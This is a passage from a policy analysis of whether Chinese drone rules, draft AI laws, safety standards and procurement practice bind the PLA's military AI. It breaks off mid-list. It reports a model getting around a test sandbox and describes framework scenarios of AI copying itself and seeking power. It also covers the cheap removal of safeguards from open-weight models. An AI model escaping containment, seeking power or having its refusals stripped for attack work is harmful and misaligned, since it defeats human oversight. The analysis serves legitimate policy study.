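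Article 59 provides that where the State Council and the CMC have separate rules on managing military drones, those rules apply. (The Chinese text leaves it unclear whether the two bodies must make such rules together.) The regulation therefore covers military drones by default, except where such rules exist. The drafters evidently distinguished this from an outright exclusion, because they wrote that the regulation "does not apply" to indoor flight.

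Read literally, the default produces some odd results. Police, customs and emergency services may fly low over their own training grounds without a flight application, needing only a confirmation an hour before take-off. The army is not on that list, so a PLA unit practising over its own range would have to apply by noon the day before. Article 39 requires designers and manufacturers to ensure that drones can avoid obstacles and land in an emergency, again without limiting the duty to civil drones. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant this to cover munitions that explode on impact. More likely, they assumed that the army already had its own rules outside the regulation, or soon would.

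The regulation does give the armed forces duties in air traffic control. It defines air traffic management bodies as the responsible offices in the armed forces and the civil aviation authorities, so a film crew that wants to fly above 120 metres may have to apply to a military office. That office must answer by 9 p.m. the day before the flight. Controllers must also give military, police, customs and emergency missions priority in the use of airspace. When a military mission requires a temporary closure, the local government has to publish the notice only 30 minutes ahead, compared with 24 hours for a major public event.

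Article 43 comes closer than any other part of the regulation to limiting the army's use of equipment. The armed forces, the police and certain high-risk sites are allowed to have devices that jam, seize or destroy drones, but they must strictly control their use under the guidance of the police or the relevant military authorities. Civilian ministries and military authorities write the detailed rules together. A published rule therefore restricts how soldiers use one kind of military hardware, at least inside China, although the army may be supervising itself.

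The regulation's definitions of micro, light and small drones also require that a person be able to take over at any time during the flight, while its definitions of medium and large drones do not. A five-kilogram drone that nobody can take over in flight therefore counts as medium, and a civil one would need an airworthiness permit. These definitions classify aircraft rather than regulate autonomous weapons, and the regulation has no rule on who may choose a target. Still, they show that Chinese drafters can write human intervention into a legal definition.

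Civil aviation offices or the police impose most of the penalties, which largely concern unlicensed pilots, unregistered drones and careless manufacturers. Officials who neglect their duties, possibly including military controllers, face discipline "according to law", but the regulation does not create an outside body to check for such neglect.

Lower-level rules exclude the army more plainly. The Ministry of Transport's safety rules (2024) cite the joint regulation as part of their legal basis but cover only civil drones. Shanghai's draft drone measures state that they do not apply to military drones. Anyone drafting a national AI law can choose among these wordings, and some existing drafts use similar ones.

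| Text | What it does with military matters | Position if no military rules exist |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 80 | The CMC regulates the protection of military networks separately | Unclear |
| Data Security Law, Article 54 | The CMC makes separate measures on military data, in accordance with the law | Unclear, though the law's general duties have a better claim to apply |
| Joint drone regulation, Article 59 | Separate rules on military drones apply where they exist | The regulation applies |
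| Shanghai's draft drone measures | They do not apply to military drones | The measures still do not apply |

Drones, like piloted aircraft before them, were an easy case for a joint rule. A mid-air collision harms both the army and civilians, so the army gains from a common system of flight applications and warnings. A targeting model on a closed network shares no space with civilians, so the CMC would gain much less from writing rules for it with the State Council.

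Other recent joint rules also cover areas where civilian and military activities overlap, and they mostly protect the military from civilians. In May 2025 the State Council and the CMC published regulations on important defence-industry facilities. According to Xinhua's (2025) summary, the regulations set up protection zones with controlled entry and require the facilities' managers to assess security risks and prepare emergency plans.

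The CAC has also issued rules with a military body, on what people may post online about the armed forces. *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the CAC and the CMC's Political Work Department were among the ten issuers of these rules, which have been in force since March 2025. China's main AI regulator and an arm of the CMC can evidently agree on a text.

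## The draft AI laws and the safety standards announced in 2026

China's most direct warnings about dangerous AI are in documents that are voluntary, unofficial or unfinished. None of them binds the PLA today, but some may become law, and its drafters will have to decide whether it applies to the PLA.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the work.

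The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how both versions of the framework treat loss of control. In the 2024 version, a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and eventually compete with humans for control. The 2025 version begins that sequence with a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also adds a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival.

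The framework also lists the danger that people without expert knowledge could use AI to design, make and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and missiles. It advises developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of their training sets. This is sensible advice for a public chatbot, but a missile institute that followed it could hardly train a useful model for its own engineers. This suggests that the drafters had civilian developers in mind.

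The framework is a voluntary set of principles and suggested measures, without penalties, from a committee that writes technical standards. The CMC could make it binding on the PLA by ordering military laboratories to follow it, and other governments would learn far more from a published order of that kind than from the framework itself.

In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued more specific guidelines for AI agents. The Straits Times reports that, under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. A rule giving users the final say would be useful in military command software, but these guidelines do not bind soldiers either.

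State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for stronger AI security in a government outlet on 13 September 2026. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He was using *anquan* in the sense of keeping threats out. A law written mainly to meet Chen's concern would protect Chinese networks from foreign AI but might do nothing about a Chinese military system that its own operators could not stop. It could even encourage the PLA to build stronger cyber models.

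### Standards and a benchmark for industry

TC260 is also working on standards that could give the framework's principles some technical content. In March 2026 it announced a working group on AI safety standards, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that by May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards at a meeting in Shanghai, attended by more than 350 people from over 200 organisations. The industry ministry counted nearly 200 key AI standards in August, according to Yan's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), but that total covers the whole AI sector, not only safety.

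The ministry is also building a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) describes a 13 July notice in which the research centre in charge sought companies and experts to help. The benchmark will score generative AI on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, and will cover 31 risks in five categories. Testers will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to find faults. They will look for invented facts, leaked data and weakness against "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety limits.

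Some of these tests, such as the one for invented facts, would suit an army, but the centre wants the benchmark to support compliance by industry. Loss of control is not one of the six headings, although it could be among the 31 risks. If the PLA obtained the tests, it could run them on a closed network and would have no reason to publish the scores.

### The scholars' draft of 2024

Two groups of Chinese scholars have written complete AI laws, and foreign readers sometimes mistake these for bills. Neither is a government bill.

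*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the more explicit of the two draft laws on military AI. Seven experts wrote it, and it circulated among legal scholars from March 2024. Article 2 covers developing, providing and using AI in mainland China. It has no equivalent of the words "to the public", which keep most military systems out of the 2023 generative AI measures.

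Article 95, headed "Exclusion Provisions", contains the exceptions. The law "shall not apply" to personal or family use, AI scientific research, or free and open-source AI. In a separate sentence, the article provides that military development and use of AI "shall be separately regulated by the Central Military Commission".

The draft's list of things to which the law does not apply omits military AI, although the heading suggests that military AI is outside the law altogether. As with the similar clause in the Cybersecurity Law, the better reading is that the CMC has to make rules but may choose what they contain. The sentence on military AI lacks the phrase "in accordance with this law", which appears in the Data Security Law and gives that law some claim to influence the CMC's measures on military data.

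The sentence would still add to the existing clauses, which cover military data and networks, by covering AI itself, from development to use. It would give the CMC a statutory task that includes testing a targeting model for mistakes as well as protecting it from intruders.

Like the data and cybersecurity laws, the draft does not define "military". A PLA laboratory might also be exempt under the exclusion for scientific research, at least until somebody put its model to use.

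The rest of the draft provides for civilian supervision. Article 59 assigns it to State Council departments and their local counterparts. Under Article 65, their inspectors may visit sites, copy records and, with approval, seize equipment, and they must keep personal information and trade secrets confidential. The article does not mention military secrets, which the drafters would have had to address if they had expected inspections of PLA sites. Article 84 requires state organs to comply with the law, but "state organs" probably excludes the armed forces.

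Some of the draft's strict duties would not apply to a military laboratory. The draft has a category of "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. Developers of critical AI must assess security risks at least once a year, prepare an emergency plan and appoint someone responsible for protection. Article 77 further requires developers of AI with broad cognitive abilities to make it safe through "value alignment and other technical means", assess it regularly and report the results to the authorities.

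### The model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences

The older text is a model law from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. DigiChina's *Translation: Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023) contains the first version. Its scope is as broad as that of the scholars' draft, and it has no military exemption. Its last three articles contain definitions, a blank for the date the law takes effect, and a rule on publishing a list of restricted AI.

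Only Article 12 mentions the armed forces. It would create a National AI Office to oversee AI and have other government departments and "military-related departments" cooperate with it according to their respective responsibilities. The Chinese phrase, *jundui youguan bumen*, means the relevant departments of the armed forces themselves, though the English translation could be taken to mean civilian bodies that deal with defence.

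Article 12's reference to respective responsibilities probably leaves military AI with the military and requires only coordination. One could also argue that the article brings the army into a system run by a civilian office. Under either reading, it gives the office no power to command a PLA unit.

The model law would have strange effects if applied literally to a PLA laboratory. It requires a permit to develop any AI on its restricted "Negative List", so the laboratory might have to send the National AI Office its safety assessment and technical documents before it began training. Article 43 would require it to publish a yearly report on social responsibility and to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise its work on a foundation model. Fines can reach 4 percent of the previous year's revenue, which means little to an army. The law was evidently written with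 companies in mind, so the lack of a military exemption is only weak evidence that it was meant to bind the PLA.

The model law's best safeguard would not bind the army even if the law applied to it. Article 50 requires that people be able to intervene or take over at any time while a restricted system runs by itself. But that duty falls on "providers", whom Article 71 defines as those who supply AI commercially or to the public, and this does not include an army that builds a system for its own use.

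The group has since revised its text. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, issued by Zhou, Cao and colleagues in June 2025, summarises the latest version without mentioning the armed forces, though a summary could easily leave out a one-line exemption. DigiChina's *Forum* on the first version called that version's link to any eventual law uncertain, but described it as an early sign of how some influential policy thinkers were approaching the question.

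### Where legislation stands

The NPC put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but nobody has published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Being in a work plan doesn't guarantee that a law will pass soon, and Geopolitechs notes that other Chinese laws went in and out of such plans repeatedly before the legislature adopted them. A 2017 government plan had called for a preliminary framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025.

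It is unclear whether China wants one AI law or several. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, reports that recent work has moved away from a single comprehensive statute. But in July 2026, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's economic planning body, promised faster work on an "Artificial Intelligence Law", according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). A month later, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI told a United Nations meeting only that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

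The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the draft plan of March 2026 called for refining AI regulations, without giving details, and for the state to use more AI in domestic security governance, including "command and decision-making". The passage does not concern the PLA, but it suggests that a law would have to deal with state users of AI as well as companies.

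### The plan of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) held a press conference on new sources of growth under the current five-year plan. A deputy director from the commission called on countries to face AI safety challenges together and jointly study safety standards (Sina, *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准*, 2026). At the same event, Luan Jie of the National Data Administration said her agency was exploring new ways to govern data security in AI (The Paper, 2026).

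AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws partly on a Bloomberg report, describes the plan more clearly. China intends to pass laws on data, computing power and algorithms and to regulate important uses of AI. It also plans ethical guidance and safety standards for AI systems from development to deployment. Officials plan to review how the rules are working, update outdated ones, monitor AI's effect on jobs and protect workers who lose out. Bloomberg described the framework as wide-ranging, and AiSeek repeats a description of it as among the most comprehensive efforts to stop AI escaping human control. The framework had no text or starting date.

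AiSeek names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as likely subjects, and none of the reported measures concerns the armed forces. One would expect a civilian planning body to leave out the army, so the omission is poor evidence of what a law would eventually contain. The legislature can add a military clause late, and the CMC can ask for one.

AiSeek identifies the official only as Wang. He is probably Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, who had set out similar aims in Shanghai in July. He said then that China would speed up AI legislation and keep AI under human control, as National Business Daily (2026) reported. The risks he listed were all civilian: misuse of data, deepfakes and leaks of private information. A foreign government that hears Chinese officials promise human control should therefore check which uses of AI they mean.

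Standards for the whole life of a system would still improve on the 2023 measures, which leave out AI that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. If the new rules apply from the start of development, they could cover a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) while it is still in the laboratory. It would then matter much more whether that laboratory belongs to the military.

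### Four ways to deal with an army laboratory

A PLA institute that trained a frontier model on its own computers for planning and intelligence work would have to worry about containing the model as well as about its accuracy. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. A military model of similar ability might do the same.

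If the law does not mention the army, and the 2023 model law barely does, it binds the institute by default because it is a statute. If its duties were like those in the scholars' draft, the institute would have to assess its model every year, keep an emergency plan and report its safety results to a State Council department, which would have no authority to demand the report. In practice the institute's officers would probably wait for instructions from the CMC. A foreign negotiator could at least point to a specific duty that the institute was neglecting. But the army could ask the legislature to adjust the law, as it did with criminal procedure in 2023.

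A full exemption would remove those duties. The CMC could still regulate the institute under its general powers, but the AI law would not require it to. An exemption for military bodies would cover everything the institute did, while an exemption for military purposes might not cover a medical model it shared with civilian hospitals, even if that model came from the same training run as a military one. Other governments would know that they could learn nothing from the law about the institute's military work.

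An AI law would most likely include a clause telling the Central Military Commission (CMC) to write parallel rules, since the data law, the cybersecurity law and the scholars' draft all have one. The institute would then answer to a military office. If the clause included "in accordance with this law", the CMC's rules would arguably need some military equivalent of the civilian safety assessments. Without that phrase, the CMC could satisfy the law with rules about passwords and secrecy. The scholars' draft doesn't set a deadline or name the subjects that the rules must cover. Drafters could easily add both, and the subjects could include containment and the power to switch a model off.

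A joint regulation of the State Council and the CMC looks harder to justify for a closed network than for shared airspace, unless a model escapes. If the institute's model got out, it would probably spread through civilian networks, and an escaped civilian model could get into military ones, so each side would want a prompt warning from the other. A joint regulation could therefore be limited to common rules on containment and incident reports, while the CMC kept sole control over what the institute used its model for. It would probably be public, as the drone regulation is. The army would probably object that an incident report would reveal to civilian officials that the model existed and that the institute had lost control of it.

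If China passes separate laws on data, computing power and algorithms, the drafters will face this choice in each law and may decide differently each time. The institute could be exempt from an algorithm law and still be affected by one on computing power, for example if it rented capacity from a civilian data centre. Article 16 of the scholars' draft would let provincial authorities hand such a centre to another operator if its operation posed significant risks, and makes no exception for centres with military customers.

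## Private developers that supply the army

The companies that China's planned AI rules would cover are also sources of military AI. In 2026 PLA buyers asked for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, the three firms that AiSeek said the November plan would probably cover. One could conclude that choosing between rules for the PLA and rules for private developers is a false choice, because a rule that binds the developers will shape what the army buys from them.

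This holds for some military AI, but it assumes that the army buys its models from the firms that built them. It often doesn't need to buy language models, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone can download them. A PLA unit can run such a model without the developer's help or knowledge.

### How a private firm becomes a military supplier

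Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and research between the civilian economy and the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), traces its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi has made it a major part of his defence policy. One of its main aims now is to bring civilian firms and universities into military work. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, although the goals appear unchanged.

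Private firms usually start by bidding for army contracts. The PLA's procurement website carries around 25,000 notices a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, and only a small share concern AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The PLA was surprisingly open about sensitive capabilities in these requests, probably because it wanted to attract commercial vendors from outside the traditional arms industry. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Such deadlines leave little time to test software that helps choose targets, though many of these contracts were probably for prototypes.

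A public contract with the PLA can lead to contracts that it offers only by invitation. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies, but classified work requires a separate clearance. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company, has that clearance and supplies the PLA with servers built around Huawei's chips.

### What CSET counted

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices, and checked a subset by hand. The notices listed 1,560 winners, and 338 of them had won at least two contracts. The researchers looked up these 338 and found that 243, or 72 percent, were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report being state-owned. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

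The often-quoted figure of nearly three-quarters is therefore a share of repeat winners, not of all suppliers or of military spending. Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions, but those with published values averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned firms. Nontraditional vendors received $100.8 million, or about 26 percent of the $387.1 million recorded for the 338 suppliers.

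The study covers only public notices, and some from early 2023 are missing. Private firms' share could be higher or lower if classified contracts were counted, although the largest weapons programmes have traditionally gone to state firms. McFaul and colleagues warn that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. The study is good evidence that private firms take part in military AI, but weaker evidence of how much of it they supply.

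Many of these vendors are also not the kind of developer the CAC regulates. Sichuan Tengden, for example, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system. A rule about chatbots would not make that drone safer. The vendor closest to a consumer AI company is iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and another for a decision-support system. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among the owners who took over.

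Civilian universities are a better example of rules applying to military work. Tsinghua University won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets to challenge drones. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Read literally, the 2026 ethics measures would require a review of similar work today if it posed risks to life, whoever the customer was.

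### DeepSeek and the PLA

DeepSeek is the private developer named most often in reports on the PLA. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's AI and can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Reuters later reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify that claim or establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

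In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models (Capital Brief, *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China's military, evading export controls*). *US official* (TVB News, 2025) reports that PLA procurement records mentioned the company more than 150 times. Later that year, Reuters asked DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry about military use, but neither replied.

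These mentions of DeepSeek do not prove the official's claim. A tender that names DeepSeek shows that the army wants the model, but not that the company sold it or helped install it. American firms use Chinese models without buying them from the developers. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen in the United States and had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. If the State Department has evidence of direct help from DeepSeek, such as engineers working on a military version, that evidence would support the claim much better than the tenders do.

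Notices from 2026 are more specific about how the army wants to run these models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the most detailed account, a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In January the PLA sought servers for a command information system that would support development with Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax on an internal network without internet access. In a notice of 10 July, it named DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment for hacking, and called for "intelligent attack". The committees reported no case of the PLA using DeepSeek in a real operation.

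The committees also found that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had made several visits to the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. This evidence is weak, but it concerns contact with a developer, which a tender alone cannot establish.

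The US government acted on some of these concerns in October 2026, when it barred federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of overstretching national security and that its commerce ministry called the restrictions discriminatory.

### From public release to a military network

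Suppose DeepSeek developed and released a new open-weight model under the current rules. The ethics measures would require DeepSeek to have its own committee review any development work that might endanger life or public order. If DeepSeek then offered the model as a chatbot in mainland China, the 2023 measures would also require the company to use lawful training data and file with the CAC, among other duties.

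DeepSeek then publishes the weights, as most Chinese labs do, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. The 2023 measures regulate services, and it is arguable whether publishing a file is a service. DeepSeek would still have its duties as the operator of the chatbot, but it could not supervise people who ran a downloaded copy of the model on their own machines. It could not see what they typed or suspend their access, and they could keep using the old version after it corrected a fault.

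The next company in the chain may be an integrator, which combines a model with servers and other software for a customer. Private integrators have won most of the PLA's contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and 100 Trust has one of the largest. An integrator that serves only the army offers nothing to the public, so the 2023 measures do not apply to that work. The ethics measures still cover its development work if that work poses risks to life, and the data law covers its ordinary business data. But civilian officials would probably struggle to inspect a classified project. The integrator did not train the model, but it is the last party in the chain that is clearly subject to civilian regulators.

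Once the integrator hands over the system, the army's own rules apply. The CMC is responsible for securing the network and protecting military data, under rules it does not appear to have published. Soldiers or military researchers can then retrain the model. As early as October 2024, the PLA issued a notice calling for GLM models on a military office network, where the army could adapt them for local use.

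The army can also do without an integrator. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 80 papers and patents, describes military researchers who used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train domestic ones. In that case, no civilian company need be involved once the weights are public, and the only remaining question is whether the ethics measures bind the PLA's own researchers, which is doubtful.

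A direct sale would keep the developer involved for longer. Zhipu, for instance, earned 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue from installing models on customers' own computers, according to *9390万元！智谱拿下大模型大单* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Most of those customers may be civilian. But if Zhipu adapted GLM for the army, the ethics measures would apply to that development work, and a regulator would at least know which company to ask. Inspection is also harder at companies with both civilian and military customers, because an inspector who comes to see a civilian model may be close to a military one.

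### What remains in a downloaded copy

The legal duty to train a model carefully stays with the developer, but anyone who receives the weights also receives the results of that training. Meeting a duty to run the service carefully does not change the weights, so those safeguards do not transfer with them.

| What the developer does | Does it affect a downloaded copy? | Would the army want to keep the effect? |
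|---|---|---|
| Makes training data more accurate | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out data on weapons | Yes, until the army adds its own | Not in a weapons laboratory |
| Trains the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, until someone retrains it | Often not, especially for hacking |
| Trains the model to avoid forbidden political content | Yes, until someone retrains it | Perhaps not for intelligence work |
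| Monitors users and handles complaints | No | It would need its own system |
| Files the service with the CAC | No | The filing has no use on a closed network |

Training models to follow the political line could do the army some harm. The US government's AI testing centre has found that Chinese open-weight models lean strongly towards the Communist Party's positions, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A model that has learned to give the approved answer about Taiwan might give an intelligence officer a poor account of opinion there, in which case a civilian rule would have indirectly harmed the army.

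### The case that civilian rules reach the PLA through its suppliers

McFaul and Bresnick point out in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that China's most capable models come from commercial labs, not from the government. If the law made those labs build more reliable models, the army would get them too. It would have no reason to undo the improvement, since officers, like civilians, do not want software that invents facts. China's planned safety standards for the whole life of an AI system could strengthen this effect.

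Small military budgets also support this view. A unit with $170,000 and four months is likely to leave most of a model unchanged, and for many tasks it would have little reason to do more. In a notice on 2 July 2026, the PLA asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. A military hospital wants roughly the same things from such a model as a civilian hospital does.

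The army can also make a civilian standard binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract. For example, it could require that the underlying model have passed the CAC's assessment, so that a small unit wouldn't have to design its own tests. But the army could waive the requirement at any time.

### The case that the army can remove the safeguards

The PLA asks for some things that a chatbot with proper safeguards should refuse. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui requested a cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick describe another request, for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" systems. A supplier could hardly deliver these without getting around the model's refusals, if the model refused at all.

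The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China write in the foreword to their November report that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model for a few thousand dollars in computing costs. That is a small part of even an average contract with a private vendor. The low cost is more worrying than it would have been a year earlier, because in September 2026 an American developer reported that the same model could build complete cyber exploits by itself.

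The PLA may not have strong safeguards to remove, since CNAS describes those on Chinese models as consistently weak even as released. If so, a foreign government that counted on the PLA's copy of a model to inherit strong refusals would be wrong about the released version too.

Retraining can also change far more than what a model refuses to do. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, found a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on data from spies, intercepted signals and satellites. The application doesn't show that anyone built the model.

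The PLA's own experts do not seem to regard a model's civilian release as proof that it is ready for war. Researchers at an artillery and air defence academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave unstable or high-risk advice, including assigning targets too aggressively, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A test for forbidden chatbot answers would probably not find that fault. Defence institutes also complained that they could not reproduce results on a poor network and that tests used too few samples.

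Some of these experts want the army to do its own verification of the models and preserve human authority over them. One set of proposals combines verification, watermarks and multifactor authentication. Watermarks and authentication help trace a model and keep intruders out, but they do not stop the model from choosing the wrong target. The army may have other safeguards that its researchers don't write about.

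The two cases are compatible because they mostly concern different safeguards. The army will probably keep a model's accuracy and reliability, which it wants for its own reasons, but remove refusals that get in its way. Civilian rules on developers can therefore reassure foreign governments slightly more about accidents than about deliberate cyberattacks. Even for accidents, the reassurance is limited, because a model that is accurate in general may still be unable to tell a warship from a ferry.

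### Evidence that would settle more of it

The most useful evidence would be the full text of PLA contracts and acceptance tests. If buyers routinely required a model with a CAC filing, or results from the TC260 tests, civilian rules would indirectly affect the army. If buyers asked suppliers to disable refusals, that would show that the civilian rules do not constrain those systems. If the contracts included neither kind of requirement, that would suggest that the army uses whatever models it can download and tests them as it chooses.

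Some of this evidence may already be in the thousands of PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues hold, which are no longer available online. Someone could search them for filing numbers, named safety standards or instructions about refusals. The requests would show only what the army asked for, but that is still better than guessing from a company's name in a tender.

Licence terms would help less. A developer could forbid military use, but it would have trouble detecting a breach on a closed network, and a Chinese company seems very unlikely to sue the PLA. A developer has more control when it runs the model on its own servers, which is partly why the Pentagon and Anthropic could have a dispute over terms of use.

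Records of ethics reviews would be more informative, especially if they showed that an integrator had registered a military project and a committee had made it change the design. A recovered drone with a model on board would also be more informative, because engineers could compare the model's weights with those of the public version to see whether anyone had retrained it. They could then test both versions on the same requests, including ones that the public model refuses.

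## What China has published about rules for its own military AI

Civilian rules only partly reach the PLA through its suppliers, and only while the army keeps the suppliers' safeguards. The army's own rules would matter most, but what China has published about rules for military AI is mostly written for other governments. The best-known text is a position paper that China submitted in December 2021 to a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

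### The 2021 position paper, point by point

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 2021 *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* covers eight subjects, from strategic security to help for developing countries. Its passages on human control, lawful use, testing and risk management are the most relevant to safety.

The paper states, "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control", but the same sentence requires only that "efforts" be made to let people suspend a system at any time. The paper defines neither "relevant" nor "control", so an officer could seemingly meet the requirement either by approving a list of targets an hour before a drone attacks them or by watching the drone's camera and confirming each shot. The paper also makes humans ultimately responsible for what a weapon does and calls for training its operators.

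In its position paper, China says countries need to ensure that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law. China already had a binding duty to check this. It joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1983, and Article 36 requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. A PLA weapon that chooses its own targets therefore needs a legal review even without the position paper, but the treaty doesn't require China to publish the review.

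The paper calls for more reliable and manageable technology, a better capacity to assess AI security, and no "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences, but it does not mention testing by name. A commander could hardly tell from this how many trials a target-recognition model must pass. One line would also restrict the military use of AI data. Read literally, that is hard to reconcile with training any military model, and the paper does not explain the restriction.

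China's paper proposes managing risk through "tiered and categorized regulation", which presumably means stricter rules for more dangerous uses. Software that orders spare parts would then face fewer checks than software that selects targets. But the paper lists no tiers, so readers can't tell which one would apply to a command system.

China filled one of these gaps four years later. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, proposes a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk. It still doesn't define the levels or set pass marks, and it leaves each country to write its own laws and ethical guidelines according to "national conditions".

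### Whether the paper commits the PLA

When China presented the position paper, its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called it the country's first proposal for regulating military AI, according to Xinhua (2021). The word "proposal" is accurate, since a foreign ministry spokesman said the next day that the aim was "advocating" a concept, according to CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military* (2021). Nearly every demand in the paper is about what "countries" need to do, and the paper does not mention the PLA.

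The paper is not a recognized form of law in China. The Foreign Ministry cannot give orders to soldiers, so the principles would bind the PLA only if the Central Military Commission (CMC) issued them as military rules.

A state can also bind itself under international law by a public statement alone. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Such a statement has to be clear and show an intention to be bound, so a list of things that all countries need to do is unlikely to qualify.

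The 2021 paper contains no promise about China's own use of AI comparable to the one China has made about nuclear weapons. The November 2025 arms control white paper, in the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, cites a 1995 statement in which China committed itself unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

The paper still has some political value. If a PLA weapon had no means of suspension, a diplomat could quote the paper to Beijing, and Beijing would have to explain itself, but the diplomat would first have to find out about the weapon.

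### A narrow definition of the weapons to ban

China has been more precise about autonomous weapons than about other military AI. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for the CCW's expert group, divides such weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which countries would ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate.

An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

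- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any point in the task.
- Once started, it cannot be stopped.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

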